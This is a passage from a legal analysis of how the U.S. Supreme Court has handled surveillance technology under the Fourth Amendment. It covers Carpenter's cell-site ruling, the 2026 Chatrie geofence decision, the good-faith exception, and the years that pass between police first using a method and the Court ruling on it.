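Stanford Law School's *A Path Forward for the Fourth Amendment* reports a broader explanation from Kerr, who calls *Riley* "classic equilibrium-adjustment". In his view, smartphones had unexpectedly expanded police power under an old rule, and the justices reversed that gain. He thinks justices of every outlook can see when a rule "is leading to outrageous results". This explanation fits the votes, since Jones and Riley both won unanimously. It does not explain why the justices disagreed about the reasons in *Jones*, so the difference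 in legal questions matters more.

### Did it matter that the justices had phones?

Owning phones may have helped the justices see how much a phone holds, but it does not seem to have determined the outcome in *Riley*. Roberts's description of daily life with a phone makes a personal influence plausible. However, the justices had a personal stake in *Jones* too. At argument, Roberts asked whether agents could put trackers on the justices' own cars, and the government's lawyer said that they could. California's judges presumably also had phones when they allowed warrantless phone searches in *Diaz*.

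The evidence on how well the justices understood technology is mixed. Grabowski, in *Are Technical Difficulties at the Supreme Court Causing a "Disregard of Duty"?* (2011), argued that several justices were embarrassingly ignorant. Scalia had called himself "Mr. Clueless" about new media, and Roberts had referred to a search engine as a "search station". The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Technology in the Courts* reports that only two justices were known to have a work email account. At the argument in *Quon*, one justice was surprised that a text message passes through a service provider instead of going straight to the other device.

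In *Moving Beyond Cameras in the Courtroom*, Papandrea (2013) examined two decades of arguments and opinions. She found that the justices used technology about as much as their peers and that their opinions mostly showed "a remarkable understanding" of it. She attributed their caution to uncertainty about how technology and social habits would develop.

*Quon* supports her. Two months after that argument, Kennedy's opinion correctly described how a message traveled from the pager to the company's receiving station and through its network, and noted that the company kept a copy. Justices have briefs, clerks and time to correct a misunderstanding before they write, so their questions at argument are weak evidence of what they understood when they ruled. Ignorance could still affect which cases they agree to hear. Grabowski suspected that it did, and the Court's refusal to hear the Ohio phone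 case is consistent with this, but the Court gave no reasons and may have been waiting for more lower courts to rule.

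## Phone location records: Carpenter (2018)

In *Jones* the justices did not decide whether police need a warrant to track someone without touching his property. That kind of tracking was already easy, because phone companies keep cell-site location information, which shows roughly where a phone's owner has been.

The Supreme Court considered phone location records in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Timothy Carpenter belonged to a group that robbed stores in Michigan and Ohio. Two magistrate judges ordered his phone companies to give the FBI his records, according to Judge Jane Stranch's opinion in *United States v. Carpenter* (2019), written after the case returned to the Sixth Circuit. One company produced records for 127 days and another for two days. Together they contained 12,898 location points, an average of 101 a day.

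An FBI agent used the location records to draw maps that placed Carpenter's phone within two miles of four robberies around the time of each. On December 13, 2010, for example, someone robbed a Detroit Radio Shack at about 10:35 a.m. Carpenter's phone had received a call at 10:24 through a tower southwest of the store. After the robbery he made a call that began on a tower to the northeast and ended on one to the north, beside an interstate highway. The prosecutor told the jury that the phone was "right where the first robbery was at the exact time". According to the Justice Department's *Cell Phone Store Robber Sentenced To 116 Years*, the jury found that Carpenter took part in six store robberies and used a gun in five.

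The FBI had no warrant and relied instead on the Stored Communications Act, part of the same 1986 law that covers pen registers. Under a standard Congress wrote in 1994, an agent must offer "specific and articulable facts" that give reasonable grounds to believe the records are relevant and material to an investigation. This is more than police must show for a pen register but less than probable cause.

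Appeals courts had largely accepted the practice. *The Reality of the Good Faith Exception* (Tokson and Gentithes, 2025) cites rulings for the government by the Fifth Circuit in 2013, the Eleventh in 2015 and the Fourth in 2016. A divided Sixth Circuit ruled against Carpenter in 2016.

The Supreme Court reversed, five to four, on June 22, 2018, about seven years after the FBI obtained the records. But police had been turning phones into tracking devices for "well over a quarter century", according to Smith and the law professor Susan Freiwald, so the delay between first use and ruling was about twice the minimum in *Jones*.

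### How Roberts reached a search

Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the majority opinion, joined by Justices Ginsburg, Breyer, Sotomayor and Kagan. He placed the records between two groups of earlier cases. *Knotts* and *Jones* were about a person's movements. *Miller* and *Smith* established the third-party doctrine, which seemed to decide the case in the government's favor because the phone companies already had the records.

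Roberts first considered people's privacy in their movements. Five justices had said in *Jones* that long-term tracking invades privacy even on public roads. Roberts thought tracking a phone reveals more than tracking a car, because people leave their cars but carry their phones into homes, doctors' offices and political headquarters. He compared phone tracking to an ankle monitor and called it "near perfect surveillance".

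A tracker on a Jeep records its location only from the day police attach it, so police must already suspect the driver. But phone companies kept location records for up to five years, and police could use them to retrace the steps of someone nobody had suspected at the time. This exposed almost everyone. The American Constitution Society's *Carpenter Fails to Cabin Katz as Miller Grinds to a Halt* counted 396 million cell phone accounts in a country of 326 million people. The records also cost police almost nothing, whereas following a suspect for four months takes a team of officers, and that expense had always limited how many people police could follow.

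The government objected that the records were too imprecise to reveal much. Roberts answered, as Scalia had in *Kyllo*, that the Court had to take account of better systems already in use or in development, and noted that companies could by then locate a phone to within 50 meters. The article *Carpenter v. United States*, on the site of the police training company Lexipol, calls this unfair, since records that put Carpenter near an adult bookstore might equally have put him at a prayer meeting five blocks away. That is true of a single reading, but four months of readings can show where a person sleeps, where he works and where he goes every Sunday. The government had also told the jury how exact the records were, which weakened its objection.

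Roberts gave two reasons not to extend the third-party doctrine to these records. They were far more revealing than the dialed numbers and checks in the older cases, and customers did not really volunteer them. People need a phone to take part in modern life, and it generates location records without the owner doing anything beyond switching it on. Short of disconnecting the phone, Roberts wrote, there is "no way to avoid leaving behind a trail of location data".

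Thurgood Marshall had made a similar argument about dialed numbers in his *Smith* dissent. But people need bank accounts too, and *Miller* remained good law. Voluntariness therefore cannot explain why the Court protected location records but not checks. The difference must be mostly in how much the records reveal, which is a matter of degree.

Having found a search, Roberts held that police must generally get a warrant for such records, except in emergencies.

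### Limits the Court set itself

Roberts called the decision "a narrow one". He expressed no view on tracking a phone in real time or on tower dumps, in which police obtain a list of every phone that connected to a tower during a set period. He left *Miller* and *Smith* in place, did not question the use of ordinary security cameras, and said the Court was not considering foreign affairs or national security.

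Roberts also limited the ruling by time. In a footnote, he wrote that obtaining seven days of location records is a search and declined to say whether obtaining fewer would be. The government had requested seven days of records from the second phone company, which produced only two. Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissenting, asked why the Court counted the days requested rather than the days received, and why it chose seven over ten, three or one. Roberts gave no principled reason for the number, and it is hard to think of one.

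### Four dissents

Each of the four dissenting justices wrote an opinion. Justice Anthony Kennedy, joined by Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, argued that Carpenter could not object when the government obtained the records because they belonged to the phone companies, just as the checks in *Miller* had belonged to the banks. Kennedy accused the majority of turning settled precedent into "an unprincipled and unworkable doctrine" (quoted in Mondaq's *Federal Appeals Courts Decline to Exclude Cell Phone Location Information*). His best argument was that bank and credit card records can reveal as much about a person as his location. Dorf on Law's *Justice Kennedy Finds Privacy Outside But Not Inside The Fourth Amendment* (2018) found his reliance on property hard to reconcile with his opinion in *Lawrence v. Texas*, which struck down a ban on gay sex on broad privacy grounds.

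Thomas argued that the Court should ask whose property the government had searched, because the Fourth Amendment protects people in "their" persons, houses, papers and effects. He wanted the justices to reconsider the *Katz* test, which he thought had no basis in the text.

Alito distinguished a search from an order to produce documents. An officer who searches a house goes through everything in it, but someone who receives an order collects the papers himself and can object in court first. Alito feared that the majority had endangered the ordinary subpoena, which requires no probable cause. Roberts replied that if a subpoena were always enough, the government could use one to get private letters or the contents of a phone from whatever company stored them. This is a good answer for anything people store with companies, but a less complete one for papers in a suspect's own desk, which a grand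 jury can often demand without probable cause.

Gorsuch would have abandoned both *Katz* and the third-party doctrine. He suggested asking whether the law gives a customer something like a property right in the records, much as someone who checks a coat still owns it. Carpenter might have won on that theory, but his lawyers had not developed it, so Gorsuch voted against him. Six of the nine justices therefore believed people can keep Fourth Amendment rights in information a company holds. Even Kennedy acknowledged that *Miller* and *Smith* might not cover the "modern-day equivalents" of a person's own papers.

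### What lower courts did next

The law professor Matthew Tokson collected all 857 federal and state judgments that applied the ruling from June 22, 2018 through March 31, 2021, and coded them by hand for *The Aftermath of Carpenter*, an article in the Harvard Law Review. In 399 of them the court applied *Carpenter* in substance. Tokson and Gentithes later gave this breakdown:

| How the court resolved the case | Cases | Share |
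|---|---|---|
| Good-faith exception, without deciding whether police had searched | 144 | 36.1% |
| No search | 143 | 35.8% |
| Search | 74 | 18.5% |
| Other grounds, such as harmless error | 38 | 9.5% |

Courts decided whether police had conducted a search in 217 cases, and found that they had in about a third. In many of the others, police had collected much less information than the FBI had on Carpenter. In *United States v. Trice*, for example, officers hid a camera near a suspect's apartment door and recorded four short clips over six hours, and the Sixth Circuit held that this was not a search.

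Roberts did not say how to weigh his reasons against each other. Tokson (2021), in *The Impact of Carpenter v. United States in the Lower Courts*, found that judges relied mainly on three of them. Judges mentioned the amount of data in 116 decisions, how revealing the data was in 93, and whether the person had disclosed it voluntarily in 61. All three correlated with the outcome. When judges discussed voluntariness, it counted against the defendant 82.6% of the time. They seldom mentioned the cost of surveillance. The number of people a method exposes had almost no effect on the outcome, and several courts expressly rejected it as a factor, although it was one of Roberts's main concerns.

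These figures are better evidence of the reasons judges give than of what persuaded them. Judges often discussed one or two factors and ignored others that pointed the same way, so some probably picked their factors after reaching a conclusion. *The Mosaic Theory's Two Steps*, a Texas Law Review note that also surveyed lower courts, puts more weight on the type of data. It argues that the Court first asked whether collecting enough of this kind of data could violate privacy, and only then whether police had collected enough.

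Few judges resisted the ruling openly. *The Aftermath of Carpenter v. United States* (Tokson, 2022) found that in 29 of the 217 decisions (13.4%) judges applied the third-party doctrine so strictly that their rulings arguably conflicted with *Carpenter*, and that this became less common over time. Tokson attributed this resistance partly to judges' attachment to familiar rules. He also reported that state courts were more receptive than federal ones, and that the party of the president who had appointed a judge made no difference. These findings suggest that the law after *Carpenter* depended more on judges' habits than on their politics.

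Defendants gained less than this suggests, because of the good-faith exception. Federal courts relied on it in 42.2% of their cases and state courts in 22.1%. Most of these good-faith cases involved the same practice the Supreme Court had just ruled unconstitutional. Some of the defendants lived in circuits that had approved warrantless tracking. Most lived in circuits that had not, where police relied on the Stored Communications Act, whose text does not mention cell phone location. On the day of the Supreme Court's ruling, prosecutors in a Fifth Circuit case about bank robberies in Houston applied for a warrant for records they already had. The trial judge suppressed the records, but the appeals court reversed in 2019.

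Tokson and Gentithes argue that the good-faith exception rewards haste. If police can plausibly read an old statute as permitting a new method, they do best to use it as much as possible before a court stops them, since the evidence they have already gathered stays admissible. The Supreme Court justifies the exception by reasoning that excluding evidence cannot deter an officer who did nothing wrong. That reasoning is convincing for the agents in Carpenter's case, who had orders from two judges, but less so for the prosecutors and police officials who decide how to interpret the statute.

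### Carpenter's own case

Carpenter was one of the defendants the ruling did not help. In June 2019 the Sixth Circuit agreed that the FBI had needed a warrant but upheld his conviction. Stranch wrote that the agents had reasonably relied on the Act, which requires warrants for some records and so appeared to take account of the Fourth Amendment. Nine years earlier the same court had held that police need a warrant for a suspect's emails, even though the Act allowed them to get the emails without one. Stranch thought the agents would not have realized from that ruling that they might need a warrant for location records.

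His sentence of 1,395 months, about 116 years, took longer to resolve. The Sixth Circuit vacated it in December 2019 because of a change in sentencing law. By then Congress had passed the First Step Act of 2018, which reduced the mandatory penalties for his gun convictions, but the trial judge held that the Act did not apply to him. The Sixth Circuit affirmed his 116-year sentence in May 2023. Under the new law it would have been 25 years (Defender Services Office, 2023). The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in February 2024 (ACLU, *Carpenter v. United States*). Sixteen months later, the justices ruled five to four in another case that the lighter penalties do apply to people whose old sentences a court has vacated (SCOTUSblog, *Hewitt v. United States*).

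### Was it wise to rule narrowly?

Carpenter and the others lost because of the good-faith exception, not because the Court's opinion was narrow. Their cases involved old location records, which the Court had addressed directly, and the same exception would have applied under a broader opinion.

The narrow ruling had advantages. The Court did not have to decide what should happen to every subpoena for business records, which was Alito's concern, and lower courts could apply Roberts's reasoning to hidden cameras and other devices without waiting for the justices. Those courts also found the ruling more workable than Kennedy had predicted.

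The good-faith exception slowed answers to the questions Roberts set aside. Police went on obtaining tower dumps under the Act without a warrant, and several courts admitted the results on good-faith grounds. On June 30, 2026, a federal trial judge in New York also relied on good faith to admit tower-dump evidence, in a case where police had obtained a warrant, and remarked on how few courts had ruled on tower dumps since 2018. In a separate sample of decisions from 2015, 2018 and 2021, Tokson and Gentithes found that appeals courts applying the exception skipped the constitutional question about half the time, compared with a fifth of the time for trial courts. The Eleventh Circuit skipped it in a 2024 case about cameras that read license plates. Unless appeals courts rule on the constitutional question, no circuit split can form, and the Supreme Court has less reason to step in.

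Roberts could have avoided part of this problem by leaving out the seven-day footnote. In *Riley* he had written one rule for all phones, however little the police looked at. A warrant requirement for cell-site records covering any length of time would still have applied to only one kind of data, and officers would have known when they needed a warrant. They did not learn until *Chatrie*, eight years later, that following a phone for an hour or two can be a search.

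## Location searches of everyone near a crime: Chatrie (2026)

In *Carpenter*, the FBI already had a suspect when it asked for his phone records. But police use a geofence warrant when they know the place and time of a crime and not who committed it. The Supreme Court held in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) that obtaining the location data is a Fourth Amendment search, even if police see only two hours of a person's movements.

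### Nineteen phones, nine phones, three names

In May 2019, a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, at gunpoint and left on foot with $195,000. Witnesses and camera footage showed that he had come from the corner of a church next door and seemed to be talking on a cell phone. Police learned nothing more, so they got a geofence warrant for Google's records.

The records came from a Google service called Location History. Once a user turned it on, it logged the phone's position about every two minutes, even when nobody was using the phone. It combined GPS with signals from Wi-Fi networks, Bluetooth beacons and cell towers. It could locate a phone to within about 20 meters and estimate which floor of a building it was on.

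The warrant set out three steps. Google first listed, without names, the 19 phones that had been within 150 meters of the credit union in the hour around the robbery. Police chose nine of them, and Google supplied two hours of movements for each, both inside and outside that circle. Police then chose three, and Google identified their owners. One was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and headed for a residential area right after it. The evidence against him eventually included a matching gun, nearly $100,000 in bands with the teller's signature, and a confession.

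Google had worked out these steps with law enforcement as requests multiplied. In *Chatrie*, Google's policy restrained the police more than the warrant did. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson noted in a concurrence that officers at first wanted the wider data and the account details for all 19 phones, and narrowed the list to nine only because Google insisted that they narrow it. The warrant gave no criteria for choosing among the phones. Three of the nine led to private homes, a school and a hospital.

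According to the Supreme Court, Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, then 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. By 2021, geofence warrants made up more than a quarter of all warrants Google received in the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* (2026). Apple reported 36 geofence warrants in 2022. Police used these warrants to investigate killings, but also stolen pickup trucks and smashed car windows.

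### Seven years in the courts

Judge M. Hannah Lauck found the warrant unconstitutional in 2022 but admitted the evidence. Police had been using the method for six years by then. In *The Fourth Amendment and Geofence Warrants*, Kerr (2022) believed hers was the first opinion on the subject by a federal judge with life tenure.

Chatrie pleaded guilty and appealed. In *United States v. Chatrie* (2024), a Fourth Circuit panel held by two to one that he had voluntarily exposed two hours of location data to Google. The same year, the Fifth Circuit disagreed in *United States v. Smith* (unrelated to the 1979 case about dialed numbers). It reasoned that even a snapshot of precise location can reveal what someone does at home, and that Google had pestered users into opting in. It also found the *Smith* warrant invalid at the first step, because Google had to search all 592 million accounts with Location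 History to find the few that police wanted, but it still admitted the evidence on good-faith grounds.

The full Fourth Circuit split evenly on Chatrie's case in 2025, and its judges wrote eight concurrences and a dissent, which the chief judge called a "labyrinth". The court no longer had a position, so its conflict with the Fifth Circuit seemed to have disappeared. The Supreme Court had also declined to review *Smith* in 2025, but it took Chatrie's case in January 2026 and ruled that June, ten years after Google's first geofence warrant.

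### Two hours

Justice Elena Kagan wrote for Roberts, Sotomayor, Kavanaugh and Jackson, and Gorsuch agreed with the result. Kavanaugh joined even though he had defended the NSA's telephone program in a 2015 opinion. Kagan found that everything Roberts had relied on in *Carpenter* applied at least as strongly to Location History, which recorded a phone's position about 720 times a day, compared with an average of 101 in *Carpenter*.

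The government's main argument was that two hours of data reveals too little to matter. Its lawyers wrote that a single stop at a doctor's office doesn't show why the person went. Kagan answered that people reasonably want to keep a single visit to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a defense lawyer private. With Location History, police can start from a place like that, or from a gun show or a political rally, and find out who came. She added that the amount of information had never decided whether something was a search; in *Katz*, the FBI had recorded only 18 minutes of conversation.

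She also thought it would be unworkable to let police have a limited period of data without a warrant. If the limit were six hours, courts would have to decide whether an officer could ask for 6 a.m. to noon and then for 12:30 to 6:30, and whether state and federal investigators could each take six hours. Kerr had raised similar questions about the mosaic theory in 2012. Kagan avoided them for phone location records by holding that the length of time is irrelevant, which also eliminated the seven-day threshold in Roberts's footnote.

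Kagan's best answer was that Google's database lets police choose whom to track after a crime. An officer who follows a man for two hours has to pick him out beforehand. An officer with access to the database can wait for a crime and then choose the two hours that matter from everything Google has stored, so the short window does little to limit police power. This explains why police may tail someone without a warrant but may not look up the same trip afterward, a distinction that puzzled Gorsuch. But banks also keep years of records that agents can choose from after the event, and police still don't need a warrant for those. Kagan relied on *Carpenter*'s view that location is far more revealing than checks and dialed numbers.

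### Clicking yes

The government also argued that Chatrie had chosen to turn Location History on. Nobody can use a cell phone without creating cell-site records, but only about a third of Google's account holders had turned on Location History, so the rest evidently managed without it.

Kagan thought the one-third figure was probably an undercount, and that the choice to turn the service on was less free than it looked. Google prompted people to do so when they opened an account and again when they set up its apps. It warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without it. Google did not tell them in the prompt how often it would record their location, how precisely, or that police might get the data. The service kept running even if users deleted the app they had used to turn it on.

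Her broader answer matters more for later cases. Almost everything people do on a smartphone requires a deliberate act, such as sending an email or uploading a photo. If that act ended their protection, the Fourth Amendment would cover a phone that is switched on but not the things people use it for. She also asked how many people would have to adopt a service before using it stopped being voluntary. The government's lawyer had said at argument that the case would be "much closer" if 80% of account holders had turned Location History on. Under that approach, people could gain or lose a constitutional right as an app's popularity changed. *Kyllo*'s "general public use" condition has the same flaw. Kagan's reasoning plausibly extends to other things people deliberately give a company, including what they type into a chatbot, but her holding covers only phone location.

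### Gorsuch's property theory

Gorsuch again rejected the reasonable-expectation-of-privacy test, as he had in *Carpenter*, and this time worked out his property theory in detail. He asked whether the data was one of Chatrie's "effects", a word that people in 1791 used for almost any personal property. Google's terms called the data "your" information. Chatrie could review, edit, export or delete it, and Google had promised to protect it from unauthorized access. Virginia law defines computer data as property. Gorsuch thought it did not matter that Google stored the data. He concluded that the government searched Chatrie's property when it made Google look through the data, and again when officers examined the results.

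Chatrie won Gorsuch's vote, which Carpenter had lost, partly because Chatrie's lawyers made the property argument. That argument avoids the question of how much surveillance is too much, but it makes a constitutional right depend on a contract that the company writes. Google could have called the data its own and removed the delete button. Phone companies' cell-site records, which most customers never see, would also be harder to describe as the customer's property.

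### The dissents

Justice Samuel Alito argued that police had not conducted a search under the law of any period. As in *Carpenter*, he began with the old rule that an order to produce documents is not a search. He imagined a travel agency that gave Chatrie advice in return for keeping a record of his road trips. A grand jury could have subpoenaed that record, Alito reasoned, and Chatrie could not have objected. He argued that Chatrie had voluntarily given his information to a business under *Miller*. He also argued that, under *Carpenter*, two hours of location data around a credit union fell far short of a complete record of Chatrie's life, and that Chatrie could have used his phone normally without Location History.

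Alito also rejected the property theory. Google had given police a spreadsheet of facts about where phones had been, and he reasoned that people don't own facts about their own movements. He argued that if Chatrie had written a memoir of his crimes, police could have asked the proofreader whether Chatrie was at the credit union. The comparison doesn't quite work, because a proofreader can answer from memory, but Google had to go through the private record to produce the spreadsheet.

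Alito was more convincing about where the ruling might lead. He asked whether police now need a warrant for someone's Amazon purchases, Google searches or Venmo payments, which can be as revealing as location data. The majority did not answer. He predicted that the ruling's restriction to location data would fade as quickly as the limits in *Carpenter* had.

No other justice joined Alito's whole opinion. Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the parts applying twentieth-century cases and *Carpenter*, but not his prediction of upheaval. In a one-paragraph dissent, she wrote that she did not object to *Carpenter* or to the decision to hear the case, but thought Chatrie had disclosed his public movements voluntarily. Justice Clarence Thomas joined only Alito's argument that the Court should not have decided the question, so just two justices, Alito and Barrett, concluded there had been no search.

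### A procedure nobody could use

By the time of the ruling, the method police used to identify Chatrie was no longer available. Google announced in 2023 that it would cut the default storage period for Location History data from 18 months to three and move the data onto users' own devices. It moved the data in July 2025 and told the Court that it could no longer answer geofence warrants for it. Other companies, including Apple, Uber and Snapchat, had received such warrants, but Google was the only one known to respond.

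Alito thought this was reason enough to refuse the case. He wrote that the answer had "scarcely any ongoing significance", and reminded his colleagues that they had urged caution with new technology in a 2025 case about TikTok. Kagan acknowledged the change in a footnote and described the service as it had worked in 2019.

Alito also wrote that the decision would send "seismic waves" through the law, which is hard to reconcile with the decision having little significance. He saw the contrast as proof that the majority was deciding more than the case required. But Kagan's rule did not depend on how Google had built its service. She held that people can expect privacy in records of where their phones have been, and phone companies still keep such records. Alito's criticism applies more strongly to the question she sent back to the Fourth Circuit, whether the three-step warrant was valid, because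 the answer depends on a procedure that Google designed and then made impossible.

Google governed the method while the courts were deciding. Police followed its rules from 2016 until 2025, and its engineers ended the searches about a year before the justices ruled on them.

### A defendant who could hardly win

Chatrie asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the police had violated the Fourth Amendment and whether the good-faith exception should apply, but the Court agreed to hear only the first question. Fourteen of the Fourth Circuit's fifteen judges had declined to exclude the evidence. Alito thought the chance of a different result was "virtually zero" because the Court had never explained what a warrant for location data must contain, so officers in 2019 could not have known that theirs was defective.

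He cited *Davis v. United States* (2011), the case about the gun in Willie Davis's jacket. Under *Davis*, courts exclude evidence only when police were culpable, for example by deliberately breaking the rules. Police will rarely be culpable for a mistake about unsettled law.

Kerr, who represented Davis and lost, argued in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Slowing of Fourth Amendment Law, and Now Advisory Opinions* (2026) that *Davis* and an earlier case, *Herring* (2009), have slowed the development of Fourth Amendment law, especially on new technology. When police try a new method, no court has yet told them it is unlawful, so they are not culpable and courts admit the evidence. A judge can rule for the government without deciding whether the method was a search. Defense lawyers know this, so they don't file motions to suppress. With fewer motions, appeals courts disagree less often, and the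 Supreme Court, which usually waits for such disagreements, has fewer cases to review.

Kerr gave examples of both effects. In *United States v. Ganias* and *United States v. Morton*, panels of the Second and Fifth Circuits had decided important questions about computer searches, but the full courts reheard the cases, relied on good faith and left the questions open. Kerr had also drafted a motion challenging how the government has internet companies preserve people's accounts. Lawyers needed only to add a client's name and a date. Some prosecutors he knew were worried about the motion, but he found it almost impossible to get anyone to file it.

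The Court decided *Quon*, *Jones*, *Riley* and *Carpenter* between 2010 and 2018, but did not rule on the Fourth Amendment and a new technology again until *Chatrie* in 2026. Kerr's research assistant counted fewer appeals court rulings on Fourth Amendment questions in 2022 than in 2002 or 1982.

The timing fits Kerr's theory only loosely. *Jones*, *Riley* and *Carpenter* all came after *Davis*, but the police conduct in them dated from 2011 or earlier, so the effect may have taken years to reach the Supreme Court. His count covers the whole Fourth Amendment, and a decline could have other causes, such as older questions being settled. Judges can also decide the constitutional question and then admit the evidence, as the Fifth Circuit did in *Smith*. Still, Tokson and Gentithes's finding that appeals courts often skip that question is consistent with Kerr's argument. His theory would also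 predict the scarcity of geofence rulings after thousands of warrants a year. He is probably right that the exception causes delay, though the evidence doesn't show how much.

Kerr guessed that the justices had left good faith out of *Chatrie* so that they would have to say what the law was. Alito thought this choice guaranteed that the opinion would be advisory. Kagan replied that the Fourth Circuit could still reconsider good faith and that *Leon* lets courts take the constitutional question first. Her reply is a sound defense of the Court's power to rule, but she did not suggest that Chatrie was likely to benefit. Leaving good faith out can clarify the law only in cases that reach the Court, and it gives defense lawyers no new reason to file a motion.

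### After the ruling

The justices did not decide whether the warrant was valid. Jackson and Sotomayor would have held that at least the second and third steps were unlawful, because officers chose the phones without having to justify their choices to a judge. *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (2026) had argued that there was probably no search, that the first step was valid in any case, and that the validity of the second was unclear. On remand, a former federal magistrate judge and a group of law professors urged the Fourth Circuit to find the warrant too broad (Law360, *Ex-Judge, Law Profs Urge 4th Circ. To Limit Digital Warrants*). The Fourth Circuit had set the case for argument by October 20, 2026 (Mealey's, *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case*, 2026).

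The ruling also left open the question of keyword warrants, which require a search engine to identify everyone who looked up a term, such as the address of a house that later burned down. Colorado's highest court held in *People v. Seymour* (2023) that this is a search under the state constitution, but upheld the warrant's scope as reasonable. An opinion in Pennsylvania's *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* found no search under federal law, partly because people can do their research in a library instead. That reasoning looks weaker after Kagan's answer about opting in. NACDL, an association of criminal defense lawyers, has advised its members to cite *Chatrie* against keyword warrants and networks of cameras that read license plates.

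After *Chatrie*, lower courts first divided over tower dumps. The day after the decision, a New York judge relied on good faith to admit tower-dump evidence. Five weeks later, on August 5, Judge Carlton Reeves in Mississippi upheld a magistrate judge's refusal to issue tower-dump warrants, according to Court Watch's *Judge Rules Tower Dumps Search Inherently Unconstitutional*. Arnold & Porter's *Signal Lost* (2026) reports that he reasoned from *Carpenter*, the Fifth Circuit's *Smith* and *Chatrie*.

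In the New York case, police already had the evidence, so the judge could admit it without settling much. In the Mississippi case, the government was asking permission for a search it had not yet done, so Reeves could not rely on good faith and had to decide what the Fourth Amendment allows. Kerr's theory describes challenges that defendants bring after a search. A magistrate who refuses a warrant avoids the problem, but has no defendant there to argue against the government. The government filed a notice of appeal on September 3 (FindLaw, 2026). The appeal goes to the Fifth Circuit, which had already found a geofence warrant invalid in *Smith* because it required a search through everyone's records.

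## What the cases share and where they differ

In each case where the date of first use is known, the Supreme Court ruled on the surveillance technology about seven years or more after police began using it.

| Ruling | Technology | First known police use | Disputed act | Vote and result | Main reasoning | Use to ruling | Act to ruling | Ruling to reversal or sharp limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
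| *Olmstead* (1928) | Wiretap | About 1917 | 1924 | 5–4, no search | No physical entry | 11+ | 4 | 39 (*Katz*) |
| *Katz* (1967) | Recorder outside a phone booth | Before 1942 | 1965 | 7–1, search | The caller tried to keep his words private | – | 3 | Stands |
| *Miller* (1976) | Bank records | – | 1973 | 7–2, no search | The customer gave the records to his bank | – | 3 | Stands |
| *Smith* (1979) | Pen register | 1960s | 1976 | 5–3, no search | The caller gave the numbers to the phone company | 10+ | 3 | 39 (*Carpenter*) |
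| *Knotts* (1983) | Car beeper | By 1976 | 1980 | 9–0, no search | Anyone could have watched the car | 7+ | 3 | Stands |
| *Kyllo* (2001) | Thermal imager | By 1990 | 1992 | 5–4, search | Police learned about the inside of a home | 11+ | 9 | Stands |
| *Quon* (2010) | Pager messages | – | 2002 | 9–0, reasonable | The audit had a proper purpose and was limited | – | 8 | Stands |
| *Jones* (2012) | GPS car tracker | By 1999 | 2005 | 9–0, search | Police physically intruded on the car | 12+ | 6 | Stands |
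| *Riley* (2014) | Phone seized at arrest | By 2007 | 2009 | 9–0, warrant needed | A phone holds far more than a pocket | 7+ | 5 | Stands |
| *Carpenter* (2018) | Cell-site records | By 1993 | 2011 | 5–4, search | The records reveal a great deal, and phone users cannot avoid making them | 25+ | 7 | Stands |
| *Chatrie* (2026) | Geofence warrant | 2016 | 2019 | 6–3, search | Location data is private even for two hours | 10 | 7 | Stands |

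Delays are in years, rounded. A plus sign marks a minimum, because police may have used the method earlier than anyone recorded. Only *Chatrie* has a firm starting date, since Google knew when it received its first geofence warrant. A dash means nobody has established the date, or the Court had already ruled on that kind of device.

The last column depends most on judgment. *Carpenter* left *Smith* formally in place, so the 39 years run to the first ruling in which the justices refused to extend *Smith*'s reasoning to a large new class of records. The figure for *Knotts* is harder to settle. It is 29 years if the concurring opinions in *Jones* undid the decision and 43 if only *Chatrie* did, though the *Chatrie* majority maintained that *Knotts* still stands.

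### How long a case takes

The courts now take longer to decide individual cases. Through 1983, the Court ruled three or four years after the disputed act. From *Kyllo* on, it took five to nine years, and seven on average. *Silverman* took about three years and *Karo* less than four, which fits the earlier pattern.

*Kyllo* and *Chatrie* spent most of that time in the lower courts. In both cases, the courts needed evidence about how a device or service worked, and the appeals court decided the case more than once.

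The delay between a technology's first use and a ruling on it shows no clear trend. Kerr estimated in 2004 that Fourth Amendment rules tend to lag at least a decade behind current technology, as quoted in Solove's 2005 reply, *Fourth Amendment Codification and Professor Kerr's Misguided Call for Judicial Deference*. Kerr's estimate has held up. Six of the eight rulings with a known first use came ten or more years after that use, including three of the four issued after his estimate.

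### Why challenges start late or not at all

A defendant's motion to suppress forces judges to approve or condemn what the police did, as the Heritage Foundation's *The Fourth Amendment and New Technologies* explains.

For decades few defendants had that option. Solove points out that the Fourth Amendment at first bound only federal officers, who make up about a tenth of American law enforcement. The Court applied it to the states in 1949 and did not require state courts to exclude evidence until 1961. So for 33 of the 39 years that *Olmstead* stood, a defendant whose phone local police had tapped could not have used the Amendment to keep the calls out of a state trial, even if the Court had called wiretapping a search. These limits must have reduced the number of challenges, but they cannot explain why *Smith* lasted equally long, because by 1979 defendants in every court could move to suppress.

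Police can also keep a method away from judges. *Fourth Amendment Anti-Theory* (Tokson, 2026), a review of a book by Kerr, reports that government agencies go to great lengths to avoid mentioning in court documents that they bought private data. Some sellers' contracts forbid agencies to mention the purchases in legal proceedings. Kerr had argued that the purchases were of little concern because few court cases involved them. Tokson replies that there are few cases because the purchases are kept secret.

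A mistaken arrest may produce no challenge either, because an innocent person whom police release has no trial at which to seek suppression of the evidence. Tokson describes Randal Reid, whom facial recognition software wrongly matched to a purse thief in Louisiana. The detective told a judge only that he had relied on "a credible source". Police arrested Reid in Georgia and held him for six days before they realized their mistake.

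Weak remedies discourage challenges from defendants who do learn of the surveillance. Kerr warned in 2011 that *Davis* would make a mistaken ruling harder to correct, since a defendant who persuades the Court to overrule it may gain nothing. The justices left open in *Davis* a possible future exception for such a defendant. *Davis* cannot have started the slowdown, because *Kyllo* had already taken nine years a decade earlier. The older good-faith ruling, *Leon* (1984), fits the timing better because it came between the early and the recent cases, but the courts that delayed *Kyllo* were arguing about what the imager revealed and whether that was private. Kerr's explanation accounts better for the eight years without a technology ruling before *Chatrie* than for the length of any one case.

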